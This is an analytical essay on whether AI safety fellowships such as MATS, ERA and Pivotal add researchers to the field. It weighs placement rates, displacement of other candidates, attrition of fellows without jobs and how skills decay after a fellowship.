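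This course was an introduction rather than a fellowship and was far less selective, accepting about three-quarters of its applicants, so a lower rate than MATS's is unsurprising. The method also tends to give lower numbers, because people who never turned up stay in the total and those with no trace online are likely to be counted as having left. If MATS had calculated its 2024 rate the same way, using only the survey answers and counting everyone else as outside the field, it would also have reported 36 percent.

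People who already worked in AI safety before a program shouldn't count as placements. BlueDot recorded what people were doing at the start of its course, and excluding the 18 who already worked in the field, about 105 of the other 324, or 32 percent, had moved into it. Some of them would have done so without the course, as some fellows would have without a fellowship, so none of these placement rates measures a program's counterfactual effect.

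Several other fellowships name places where alumni have gone, which is weaker evidence. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of more than 200 fellows as working to reduce risks from advanced AI, or at most 13.5 percent. ERA presents the list as a selection, so the real rate must be higher. The list is also partly out of date, since it places one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI while a profile above it lists her at Microsoft.

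Pivotal lists employers of its 129 alumni, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Timaeus, and a few organizations that alumni founded. It also lists Anthropic's fellowship and doctorates at four institutions. A person who went from Pivotal to Anthropic's fellowship and then to a job at Anthropic could therefore count twice as a Pivotal placement, once before they had a paid position and once after.

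For governance fellowships, it is harder to decide what counts as AI safety work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute among the destinations of that year's alumni, but a Senate aide might spend most of the week on AI legislation or hardly any of it. The record 74 people who took GovAI's three-month fellowship in 2025 may also move into temporary research posts. That year, for example, GovAI offered three of its former research scholars more permanent roles, so someone who went from another fellowship to a scholar post there would not yet have had a lasting job.

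### How high placement rates fit with a shortage of jobs

These figures make it likely that most people who finish a selective, full-time fellowship are still doing some kind of AI safety work a year or more later. The share is probably between 65 and 80 percent for MATS and may be somewhat lower for the other late-stage fellowships, since Clay's estimate is probably too high. The share with paid positions is smaller, but the difference is hard to estimate because MATS and Clay don't separate jobs from grants and doctorates.

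These placement rates are consistent with the earlier estimate that there are too few openings. In the middle case, about 1,390 fellows a year compete for 410 suitable jobs. If MATS trains 380 people a year and 75 percent of them get such jobs, they fill 285 of the openings. The remaining 1,105 people then compete for 125 jobs, about one for every nine people. This calculation overstates how many openings MATS fellows take, because some of the 75 percent do independent research or study for doctorates. But it illustrates how one program could place most of its fellows while most people from less selective programs found no suitable job.

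For the same reason, MATS may struggle to keep its rate at 75 percent as it grows. That figure covers people who finished before 2026, when a cohort had at most about 100 fellows. MATS now runs larger and more frequent cohorts, and if the number of suitable jobs doesn't grow as quickly, its fellows will increasingly compete with one another.

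## What a placement adds to the field

A fellowship can place most of its alumni without making the field any larger. Suppose someone finishes MATS and takes a research job at a nonprofit. If she would have got the job without MATS, the program has added little. Even if she wouldn't have, the nonprofit might have hired an equally good runner-up, in which case the field has no more researchers than it would have had anyway. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, so it depends on both what the fellow would have done otherwise and whom the employer would have hired instead.

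There is little evidence on what a placement adds to the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 training programs had published about their results. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, or any evidence on whether employers would have filled the same jobs anyway. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programs.

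### What participants report

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 percent of those who replied said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This is weak evidence about careers, because the figure combines two quite different answers and the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Someone who spends a summer on a project will usually think the resulting post wouldn't exist without the program, but they might have become a researcher anyway.

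Among MATS alumni who had got past a first job interview, only 8 percent said the program had contributed nothing to their progress. About half said it had improved their skills, and 38 percent said it had given them achievements that employers could easily recognize. A few respondents described harm, including one who said the program had slowed their involvement in the field.

Thomas-Walters also notes that 30 percent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. But someone might also be willing to come unpaid because they think they need the program, so this answer is weak evidence for her claim.

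In a later survey of 123 alumni, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS warns that these are personal impressions, mostly from engaged and successful alumni. The breakdown still matters because better skills can help the field get more done, while a better résumé may only change who gets the job.

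Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. The 2024 survey gives this some support. Ten percent of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months.

In AI Safety Camp, small teams work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. For an outside assessment, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up 101 people from three past camps. Of these, 21 had published AI research for the first time after the camp, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

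Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants and got 24 replies. Four people called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else among its 249 participants, the share is 1.6 percent. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10 percent. Of the 24 respondents, 17 (71 percent) had a job or a side project in AI safety, so counting everyone active in the field would have made the camp look far more effective.

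The 5 to 10 percent figure is a rough estimate. Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the eight would have published anyway. The camp's organizers commissioned the work, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed. The estimate also doesn't transfer to MATS. Its fellows get more intensive help, which should increase the effect, but they probably have better alternatives, which should reduce it.

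### Comparing fellows with near misses

A better method would compare fellows with near misses, the applicants who almost got a place. Both groups wanted to do the work and looked about equally promising, so a later gap between their careers would probably be due to the program. Suppose that 18 months later, 70 percent of the last people admitted and 55 percent of the near misses work in AI safety. Then the program raised the rate by 15 points, and 55 of every 70 placements in this group would have happened without it.

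Thomas-Walters proposes a refinement, regression discontinuity. A researcher plots applicants' later outcomes against their application scores, fits a trend on each side of the admission cutoff, and measures the gap between the two trends at the cutoff. The trends account for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway. Economists and sociologists have used the method to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

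This would take a fellowship fairly little work, because it already has the scores and most careers are visible online. It would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores for research. It should publish its definition of success before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, as one commenter pointed out, a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favorable.

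No AI safety fellowship appears to have published such a comparison. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it hasn't released the results. He doesn't say whether it followed rejected applicants. ML4Good says it will try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

The comparison works only if near misses are similar to the people admitted, and there is some reason to think they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers after judging their promise earlier. The later ratings typically differed from the earlier ones by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had first seemed "below average". At MATS, coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of those fellows.

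Regression discontinuity would be difficult to use at MATS because mentors' rankings decide admission. A score determines which 600 or so applicants reach the last stage, but those who barely reach it almost never receive an offer. The most useful comparison would therefore be between the last fellows each mentor accepted and the people on that mentor's waitlist.

That leaves few people to compare. Comparing the 63 people from the summer 2026 waitlist with 63 fellows, at rates of roughly 60 and 75 percent, would give a margin of error of about 16 points either way on the difference, so a real effect of 15 points could easily be indistinguishable from zero. Pooling four cohorts of that size would cut the margin to about 8 points.

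Also, some near misses reapply to MATS, and others presumably go to competing programs. If many end up at ERA or Pivotal, comparing them with MATS fellows measures how much better MATS is than the next fellowship. That would help a donor decide whether to fund more places at MATS, but it would understate what fellowships achieve together.

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good had a different objection. In a cohort of 15, most of the program's value may come from the best three people, and no narrowly rejected applicant resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data on this, but she agreed that the method measures the effect on people near the cutoff. The method could therefore show whether a program should grow from 60 places to 70, but would be much less useful for deciding whether the program should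 exist.

A lottery among the strongest applicants would avoid this problem, because some of the very best would miss out by chance. Kidd opposes one for MATS. He says that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that he doesn't want to waste their time on a weaker cohort when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters replied that studying past applicants would not affect any mentor or cohort.

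### Who else would have filled the post

Even a perfect comparison of fellows with narrowly rejected applicants would not account for displacement, which occurs when one candidate takes a position that another capable candidate would otherwise have filled.

Suppose a fellowship places 80 people, and employers would have filled 50 of those posts without it. The table splits the 50 further to show what the fellowship adds.

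| Without the fellowship, the post would have gone to | Posts | What the fellowship adds |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 20 | Better skills |
| Another candidate | 30 | Whatever the fellow does better than that candidate |
| Nobody | 30 | Up to one more person in the field |

The field grows by at most 30 people, although the program can truthfully report 80 placements. If ten of those 30 fellows would otherwise have filled different AI safety jobs that now stay empty, the field gains only 20 people. The example also assumes that the 30 candidates who lost out don't fill other jobs that would have stayed empty, which is reasonable if the field has more candidates than jobs.

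The rest of the gain comes from better hires, and its size depends on how much researchers differ in the useful work they do. If each of the 30 fellows who displaced someone does 10 percent more useful work than that candidate would have, they add the work of three extra people. If each does twice as much, they add the work of 30. Someone who thinks a few researchers do most of the valuable work can therefore accept a lot of displacement and still consider the program worthwhile. Fellowships also save employers some of the cost of finding and assessing candidates, even when the number of hires doesn't change.

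How many posts would have been filled without the fellowship depends on whether the number of posts is fixed. If employers have exactly 80 posts and plenty of qualified applicants, they fill all 80 either way, and headcount doesn't rise. If they create a post for every qualified person they meet, nobody displaces anyone, and the field gains up to 60 people, since 20 of the 80 fellows would have been hired anyway.

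AI safety probably lies between these extremes, and where it lies varies by type of work. Because fellows looking for work probably outnumber suitable openings, most junior research posts would otherwise have gone to another capable person. But employers are cautious about hiring, so a fellow with a convincing reference may fill a job that would have stayed empty. Someone trained as a head of operations would be even less likely to displace an equally good candidate.

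A founder can add more than one job to the field. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. If he is right, MATS deserves some credit for each job at Apollo held by someone who wouldn't have found an equivalent one elsewhere.

### The French experiment

Displacement is hard to see because the people who lose out are usually outside the program's data. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed an experiment in France to detect it, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They studied a program for young people with at least two years of higher education who had gone six months or more without stable work. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable jobs. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, most of it only if the person found and kept a job lasting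 at least six months.

The experiment covered nearly 30,000 job seekers in 235 local areas. Crépon and colleagues first randomly set the share of eligible job seekers in each area who would be offered help, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and then randomly chose who would get the offer. They could therefore compare people who received no offer in areas where some job seekers did with people in areas where nobody was offered help.

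According to the research network J-PAL, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than others in the same areas. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have it than people in areas without the program. Compared with areas without the program, the offer therefore raised recipients' chances of long-term work by only about 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Only 35 percent of those offered help enrolled, so people who turned it down also faced stronger competition. By twelve months, people offered help were no more likely to have long-term work than others in their areas.

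Displacement was greatest in the most competitive job markets, where people not offered the program were 7.7 points less likely to have long-term work than similar people in areas without it. Crépon and colleagues also found stronger effects where graduates competed mainly with one another. But the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10 percent level, and they couldn't show that displacement grew as the program reached more people in an area.

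Displacement could also distort a comparison of fellows with near misses. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom would find jobs without the fellowship. If the program helps ten more fellows get jobs that near misses would otherwise have taken, the employment rates become 60 and 40 percent. The comparison then shows a 20-point effect, even though the number of people employed hasn't changed. If the ten jobs would have gone to other applicants instead, the comparison shows a 10-point effect and doesn't capture the displacement.

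Junior AI safety researchers likely face the kind of competition that Crépon and colleagues found, since they have similar training and apply for the same few jobs. However, the size of the effect in France doesn't apply to AI safety. The French agencies mainly helped people search for jobs, while a fellowship gives months of supervised research and may make someone employable who wasn't before. The experiment also measured the number of jobs, so its results would not show any benefit from better hires. And employers had only months to respond, whereas over several years donors and founders can create new AI safety posts if good candidates are available.

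Kidd's argument about speed also depends on displacement. The French program got some people into work sooner, but partly by making others wait. A fellow who starts a job a year earlier adds a full year of work to the field if the job would otherwise have stood empty. If a runner-up would have done the job that year, the field gains only the difference between the fellow's work and the runner-up's.

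The experiment would be hard to repeat in AI safety, which doesn't have 235 separate labor markets. Thomas-Walters suggests an easier approach, asking hiring managers when they fill a post who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The closest evidence she found was a report by 80,000 Hours on its headhunting, which mentioned 15 cases where an organization hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. Those employers might not have found these people on their own, but they might still have hired somebody else.

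## What fellows do when no job is open, and who leaves

A fellow who finds no paid position has choices other than leaving AI safety, the outcome assumed in Premise 3. She might keep looking for a job in the field while living on an extension, a short grant, a second fellowship or her savings. She might also work outside the field but plan to come back. She counts toward attrition only if she has stopped looking altogether.

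Outsiders can't tell whether someone has left AI safety or taken other work temporarily. A LinkedIn profile that lists a software job at a bank, for example, doesn't show whether the person still applies to safety teams. Even the person may not know whether they have left for good, because a job that was meant to last a year can turn into a career.

The timing of a survey matters too. Suppose 100 fellows finish without a job, and 20 percent of those still waiting give up each year. Another 40 percent of those waiting find a job each year in an easy job market, compared with 20 percent in a hard one.

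| Fellows who have given up | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy job market | 20 | 28 | 33 |
| Hard job market | 20 | 32 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an early survey can miss the difference between the two markets. After two years, almost the same number of people have left in both, although 50% more eventually leave in the hard market. In practice, people would probably give up sooner if they saw few openings, so the difference would show up earlier.

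### Extensions and short grants

MATS now pays for its extensions, but in spring 2024 fellows had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. They also needed a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied, and its follow-up results cover only those 36.

Of the 18 who replied about five months after the extension ended, six were doing independent research and three had no work. All nine could have been waiting for a job, and MATS notes that several people were still looking for something permanent. One fellow was building skills in industry and had probably left safety work only temporarily. Another had joined a leading AI company in a role unrelated to safety, and may have left safety work temporarily or for good.

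MATS did not report that any of the 18 had given up on AI safety. That is some evidence against premise 3, but five months is a short time, and people who had given up may have been less likely to reply.

MATS saw the three fellows' lack of work as partly its own failure. It attributed their situation partly to there being fewer safety jobs than people who want them. It also mentioned limited backup plans, trouble moving from supervised research into industry, and differences in skill and research experience. At least one of the three had hoped to join a leading AI company.

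MATS surveyed 16 fellows near the end of the extension. Most were worried that safety jobs were scarce and competitive, and a few were considering another round of MATS as their best realistic option.

Short grants used to be a common way for fellows to keep working. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, about 33 of the 43 respondents from the summer 2023 to summer 2024 programs and their extensions had received funding after MATS, compared with about 9 of the 30 from the winter 2024–25 program and its extension.

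This drop doesn't show that grants became harder to get. The later fellows had less time to apply, and some of the earlier fellows needed a grant to take an extension. The analysis also counted blank answers as no funding.

### Second fellowships

In Clay's data on nine late-stage programs, 72 of 647 people (11.1 percent) had done another fellowship afterward. The rate was 20.2 percent at ERA and 6.9 percent at MATS.

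This surprised Clay, because he had chosen programs that could lead straight to a job. A repeat fellow takes up a place and a mentor's time that could have gone to someone new. At MATS, a ten-week place costs about $30,000 in stipend and compute alone. If people repeat because they can't find work, the field is paying to train the same person twice without easing the shortage of jobs.

One reader of Clay's results was less worried, because a fellowship gives people money and mentoring while they change careers, and some need six months of that rather than three. In this reader's view, a second fellowship is no more wasteful than a second year of a master's degree.

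Some fellows may also be moving on to programs that expect more experience. Another reader, who had applied to several of these programs, thought MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. Clay's numbers fit this. At MATS, 15.1 percent of fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, more than twice the share who did one afterwards, while at ERA the pattern was reversed. Clay also counted 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI and six between ERA and MATS, though he didn't say how many went in each direction.

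But a shortage of jobs could produce the same pattern. If employers prefer MATS alumni, ERA alumni will more often need something else to do, and another fellowship is an obvious choice. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking repeat fellows whether they had applied for jobs first and would have taken one.

Either way, only a small share of fellows without jobs go on to a second fellowship. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, about 980 of the 1,390 fellows looking for work each year have no suitable opening. If most of them did another fellowship, Clay should have found far more than 11 percent doing so. His figure is somewhat too low because his data include current fellows, who haven't had a chance to do another. But second fellowships are also hard to get, since many programs accept only a few percent of applicants. Only about 13 people in his data, or 2 percent,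 seem to have done other fellowships both before and after the one he studied.

### Waiting without pay

Someone who gets neither an extension nor a grant may keep working unpaid. Most public accounts of this come from people who don't mention having done a research fellowship, and people who write about their job search are unusual. These accounts illustrate what waiting can involve but can't show how common it is.

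In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, Pauliina (2025) described spending about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. After many rejections, Pauliina began offering free help to existing projects instead. The EA Hotel, which gives cheap or free food and lodging to people trying to improve the world, supported this work.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) described six months of volunteering alongside paid freelance work. Marais, a web designer, redesigned one AI safety organization's website and another's events page. This had produced some promising leads but no paid contract.

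Others keep applying. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, one job seeker reported submitting 51 job applications between January 2024 and April 2025 and receiving 50 rejections. Seven work tests in the last four months of that period took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total.

Pauliina and Marais were still trying when they wrote, so neither counts toward attrition. But both had some way to support themselves. In the discussion of Pauliina's post, one person advised having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year. Another had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary and used up most of their savings. Several people replied that anyone with children, student debt or no family support should earn money first.

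Karen Maria Alston, who was also trying to move into AI safety, replied to Marais by asking whether the field was selecting for people who could afford a long period of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. She had seen professionals spend months learning and volunteering, then leave for other sectors, and one of her mentors was leaving because she had to support her family. Marais wondered whether some of this selection might be appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors.

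A founder who can't stand uncertainty will probably have a bad time, but being able to pay rent for a year without a salary is mostly a sign of having savings. If waiting is expensive, the people who leave first won't necessarily be the weakest candidates, and a program's average placement rate won't show this.

### How many leave

The MATS surveys give a loose upper limit on how many of its alumni have left the field. In the 2024 survey, 16 of the 72 respondents were not working or interning on alignment or researching it independently. MATS didn't publish a full list of what these 16 were doing, but they presumably included a postdoctoral researcher who still thought about alignment in their spare time, and at most one person working on AI capabilities.

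Another alumnus had been applying for years to any AI safety job that fit their constraints. They had tried short grants, found them too stressful and were starting to doubt that they would add much to the field. They hadn't left when MATS asked, but they might well have a year later.

More recently, MATS said that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni were in AI safety or security. The other 25 percent includes people who are unemployed and applying for jobs, people who are temporarily doing something else, and people who have left for good. If half of them still hope to return, which is a guess, about one in eight alumni has left for good.

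Premise 3 is about fellows who don't find a paid position, so the better comparison leaves out those who do. Suppose 60 percent of MATS alumni have paid positions in the field. Then 40 of every 100 alumni have none, and 15 of those 40 still do some kind of safety work. At most 25 of the 40 have left, and if half of those hope to return, only 12 or 13 have left without hoping to come back. But if 70 percent have paid positions, at most 25 of the remaining 30 have left. MATS doesn't publish the share with paid positions, so we can't tell from its data whether most fellows without one leave.

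Clay estimated that about 80 percent of the people he found worked in AI safety and that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. If none of those 30 is also in the 80 percent, about 100 people were doing something else. He didn't say how many of them were studying, looking for work or settled in another career.

The 30 people at AI companies matter for a different reason. One of Clay's readers thought the number of alumni in such jobs was critical for judging fellowships, because these companies are creating the risk. A fellow who joins an AI company to make its models more capable could be worse for safety than one who joins a bank. But these 30 people don't clearly support premise 3. Some may have turned down a safety job for a role they liked better, while others may have wanted to join the company's safety team and taken the job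 they could get.

### Why they leave

In some cases, the lack of a job clearly contributed to people leaving. A former software developer in Canada took a master's degree to move into AI policy, then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy and to organizations connected with the International AI Safety Report, but got no interviews. The developer gave up about a year after finishing a government internship, and wrote in *An AI safety career switch postmortem* that things would probably have been different if a single application had got anywhere.

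The same account also mentions too little policy experience, public spending cuts and the small number of jobs in Canada. t14n, who gave up after several years of looking for research and engineering roles, blamed a lack of both skill and hiring funds. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), an independent researcher lost funding after producing results that weren't obviously good enough for the funder to continue, and had not built relationships with people who could have persuaded other funders.

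A lack of skill is hard to distinguish from a lack of jobs, because someone who wasn't good enough for an employer's only opening might have been hired if there had been five.

People also leave for reasons that have less to do with the number of jobs:

- They may get a better offer. Machine learning engineers can work for many employers outside AI safety, some of which pay more.
- They may be unable to get a visa. Between 30 and 50 percent of the 16 fellows in MATS's end-of-extension survey raised visas or location as a concern. MATS notes that the United States typically limits non-citizens to visits of three months, while some could do independent research in London for up to six.
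- They may burn out. One MATS alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", though the connections made at MATS had helped.
- They may change their minds. A few of the 16 fellows were considering other causes or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, or wondered whether alignment could be solved at all.

A suitable job would prevent some of these departures. Someone with a visa problem could stay if an employer sponsored them, and a steady salary and colleagues would help someone worn out by short grants. But a job offer would do little for someone who has decided that alignment is impossible. So even an accurate list of reasons for leaving wouldn't show how many people left because they had no job. One would also have to know who would have stayed if offered a job.

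No study of AI safety seems to show whether people who left would have stayed for a job, and neither MATS nor Clay has published figures on it. Employers could find out fairly cheaply by checking, two years after hiring, whether the people they hired and the runners-up are still in AI safety. If many more of the runners-up had left, that would be good evidence for premise 3, particularly if the two groups had looked about equally strong.

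### What happened when research grants were late

The closest evidence comes from American medical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied people whose laboratories received grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. One of its standard grants, the R01, funds a research project for several years. The lead scientist can then apply to renew it, but even when the NIH agrees, the new money sometimes arrives after the old money has run out.

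Tham and colleagues compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days for this money with laboratories that had no such gap. All of them eventually had their grants renewed, which is useful because a laboratory that loses its grant outright may have had weaker staff to begin with.

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period. Suppose the share of people without a job rises from 5 to 12 percent in the laboratories with a gap and from 5 to 9 percent in the others. The estimated effect of the gap is then 7 minus 4, or 3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the gap.

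Tham and colleagues followed individuals by linking universities' payment records to earnings and tax data, the 2020 census and publication records. This let them see who had stopped working in the United States, without relying on people to answer a survey.

In laboratories with only one R01 grant, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States. This was a 40 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 percent. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points.

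About half of the people who lost US jobs because of a funding gap appear to have left the country for good, and they were 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Both effects were larger for trainees. Few of those who left therefore seem to have continued their research abroad. Tham and colleagues also did not find a shift into American industry.

A funding gap had no such effect in laboratories with several R01 grants, probably because the scientist in charge could pay people from another grant until the late one arrived. This makes it more likely that the missing money drove people out of the smaller laboratories.

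The study shows that a field can lose trained people after a fairly short interruption in funding, even when the money eventually comes. This matters for AI safety because fellows on a grant, like trainees in a small laboratory, depend on funding that can end before they have anywhere else to go. However, the effect was limited to an extra 6.1 departures per 100 trainees.

The effect was probably larger among trainees who lost their pay. Not everyone in a laboratory goes unpaid when there is a gap in its grant, since universities may cover some salaries. If only a quarter of the trainees lost their pay, which is a guess, and the gap affected only them, about 24 of every 100 in that group would have stopped working in the United States because of it. That would be a serious loss, though most would still have stayed.

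These numbers may not hold for fellows. The trainees already had a place in a laboratory and lost some of its funding, whereas many fellows have never had a job in the field. Fellows who expect to spend some months looking for a job may have planned for it. But the search can last much longer than the wait for a delayed grant, and no one has promised them a job at the end.

Leaving the country may also disrupt an AI safety researcher's work less than a medical researcher's. A foreign postdoc whose visa depends on a laboratory may have to go home and have few ways to continue their research there. An AI safety researcher can often work elsewhere, and about 45 percent of the fellows on MATS's spring 2024 extension worked remotely. Fellows with programming skills also have more opportunities in ordinary technology companies than many medical researchers would, so a funding gap might push more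 of them into industry. Some would later return to AI safety, but others would find they liked the new job and stay.

Premise 3 is therefore probably true of some fellows but too strong as a general claim. Many keep going for months or longer without a paid position, and some who take other work still hope to return. It is unknown how many eventually leave because no job came up, especially for the less selective programs, whose fellows probably face the longest wait.

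## What happens to skills after a fellowship

Premise 4 is that when fellows leave without a job, the field loses what they learned. Nobody seems to have measured how much skill people lose after an AI safety fellowship. MATS has asked alumni what they gained from the program, but not how much of it they could still do a year or two later. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments and a study of Greek schoolteachers.

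How fast skills fade matters mainly for fellows who return to AI safety, or might. A fellow who leaves for good may remember everything and still contribute nothing to the field.

### What a fellow can lose

A fellowship can give someone technical skill, research judgment, knowledge of current work, contacts and a reference from a known mentor. These probably fade at different speeds, and a job that maintains one may not maintain another.

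Technical skill includes writing code, training models and tracking experiments. An ordinary machine learning job uses much of it, sometimes more than a fellowship does. One alumnus told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Many fellows also arrive with much of this skill, since 60 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey had a master's degree or a doctorate.

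Research judgment means choosing a question worth asking, noticing when a result is misleading and knowing when to drop a project. MATS reported that fellows on the spring 2024 extension had more trouble with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming, and that they often learned by trial and error. A doctorate in another subject would maintain some of this judgment, but an engineering job in which a manager sets the goals would maintain less.

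A fellow's knowledge of current work goes out of date even if they forget nothing. By the end of 2024, for example, MATS noted that Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing AI models, had become more popular, so someone who had learned a different tool might still have to learn Inspect. AI tools are also changing which skills employers want. Alumni can keep up to some extent by reading papers, and many find it useful to stay in MATS's Slack workspace, where people discuss recent research and share job openings.

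In the 2024 survey, 63 percent of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54 percent had met a mentor or adviser, while 15 percent had made no connections of the kinds listed. One respondent had been discussing research with their mentor for almost two years. Others heard from researchers who wanted comments on a draft. These contacts probably last longest between people who still work on similar problems.

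Knowledge that former fellows still have can go unused when people lose touch with them. MATS describes new fellows who set out to extend a former fellow's research but at first didn't know about them. An early conversation with the former fellow might have saved the new fellows some work.

A mentor's reference also goes out of date, because two years later the mentor can describe the project but not how the person works now. A machine learning job provides a newer reference, though perhaps from someone AI safety employers have never heard of. Published work should stay useful for longer, and about three-quarters of the fellows on the spring 2024 extension published their results in some form.

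### Experiments on forgetting

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles, then dropped 11 outliers. In a typical study, researchers trained people to do a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. The paper reports the loss of skill between the two tests in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary.

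After more than a year without practice, the average skill loss was 1.27 standard deviations, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would then score lower than 90 percent of trainees did just after training.

People can lose 1.27 standard deviations and still keep most of the skill. Suppose trainees average 90 out of 100 after training. If they practiced until they were all about equally good, the standard deviation might be only 5 points, and that loss would bring the average down to about 84. With a standard deviation of 20, the average would fall to about 65.

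The evidence on long gaps in practice is also thin. Only three of the results, covering 275 people, involved gaps of more than a year, and Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, notes that about half involved a week or less. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days but 0.65 after one to three months. People don't usually regain a skill by going longer without practice, so the studies probably differed in their tasks or participants. The averages therefore can't show how quickly any one skill fades.

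Some of the comparisons suggest that fellows' skills could be vulnerable to loss. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and a fellow's work is almost entirely cognitive. Losses were also much larger when the conditions of the second test differed from those of the training (2.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.94). A fellow who returns to work with a new employer and supervisor, and with unfamiliar code, also faces different conditions. But only four results came from studies that changed the conditions.

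The research is a poor guide to fellows for other reasons too. About 88 percent of the results came from laboratory studies. Arthur and colleagues also excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads, but a fellow who reads papers and tries out ideas at weekends is still practicing. Arthur and colleagues cite a finding that people with earlier training in a subject retained more, even when everyone had reached the same level by the end of the course. So someone with a doctorate in machine learning may keep more from a fellowship than someone who learned to train models during it.

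Losses were smaller in research on workplace training. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with only modest losses on complex tasks. The size of the loss had no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. However, according to Tatel, none of the gaps was longer than 180 days, so these results don't show what happens after a year.

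The most recent review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports. It estimated that people who stop using a skill lose half their initial gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13. It covered only skills that involve physical movement, so a fellow's ability to design an experiment might fade at quite a different rate.

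People also tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes a researcher who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. In early studies of this kind, people couldn't match their old performance at first but relearned the skill in less time than it had originally taken. A poor result on a returning fellow's first coding test might therefore overstate how much skill they have lost for good.

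### The Greek teachers

Employers presumably hire the strongest candidates first, so the fellows who wait longest for a job might have been weaker from the start. Comparing them with fellows who found jobs quickly would therefore not show how waiting affects skill. Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2020), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, avoided this problem by studying teachers whose place in the queue depended mostly on the calendar.

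Greece used to guarantee education graduates a job in a public school, but they often had to wait years for a vacancy. The government ranked graduates in each subject by the date they received their degree. Two people who finished in the same month might receive their degrees a week apart because one examiner was slower to enter a grade, and the first might then start teaching a year before the second. Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers like these and found no sign that those further down the list had been weaker students.

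One study measured teachers' performance by their students' test scores, using records from 22 high schools. If a teacher had spent a year waiting instead of teaching, her students scored about 0.05 standard deviations lower. That is small compared with the differences among students, but it is 23 percent of a standard deviation in teacher effectiveness. Her students were also 1.8 percentage points less likely to get into university, compared with a usual rate of 67 percent.

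Part of this gap is experience that the waiting teacher never gained. To estimate how much skill she actually lost, Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers who had equal experience but had waited for different lengths of time, this time using averages for school districts across the country. In their model, skill changes each year as follows:

skill next year = skill this year × (1 + experience gain − depreciation)

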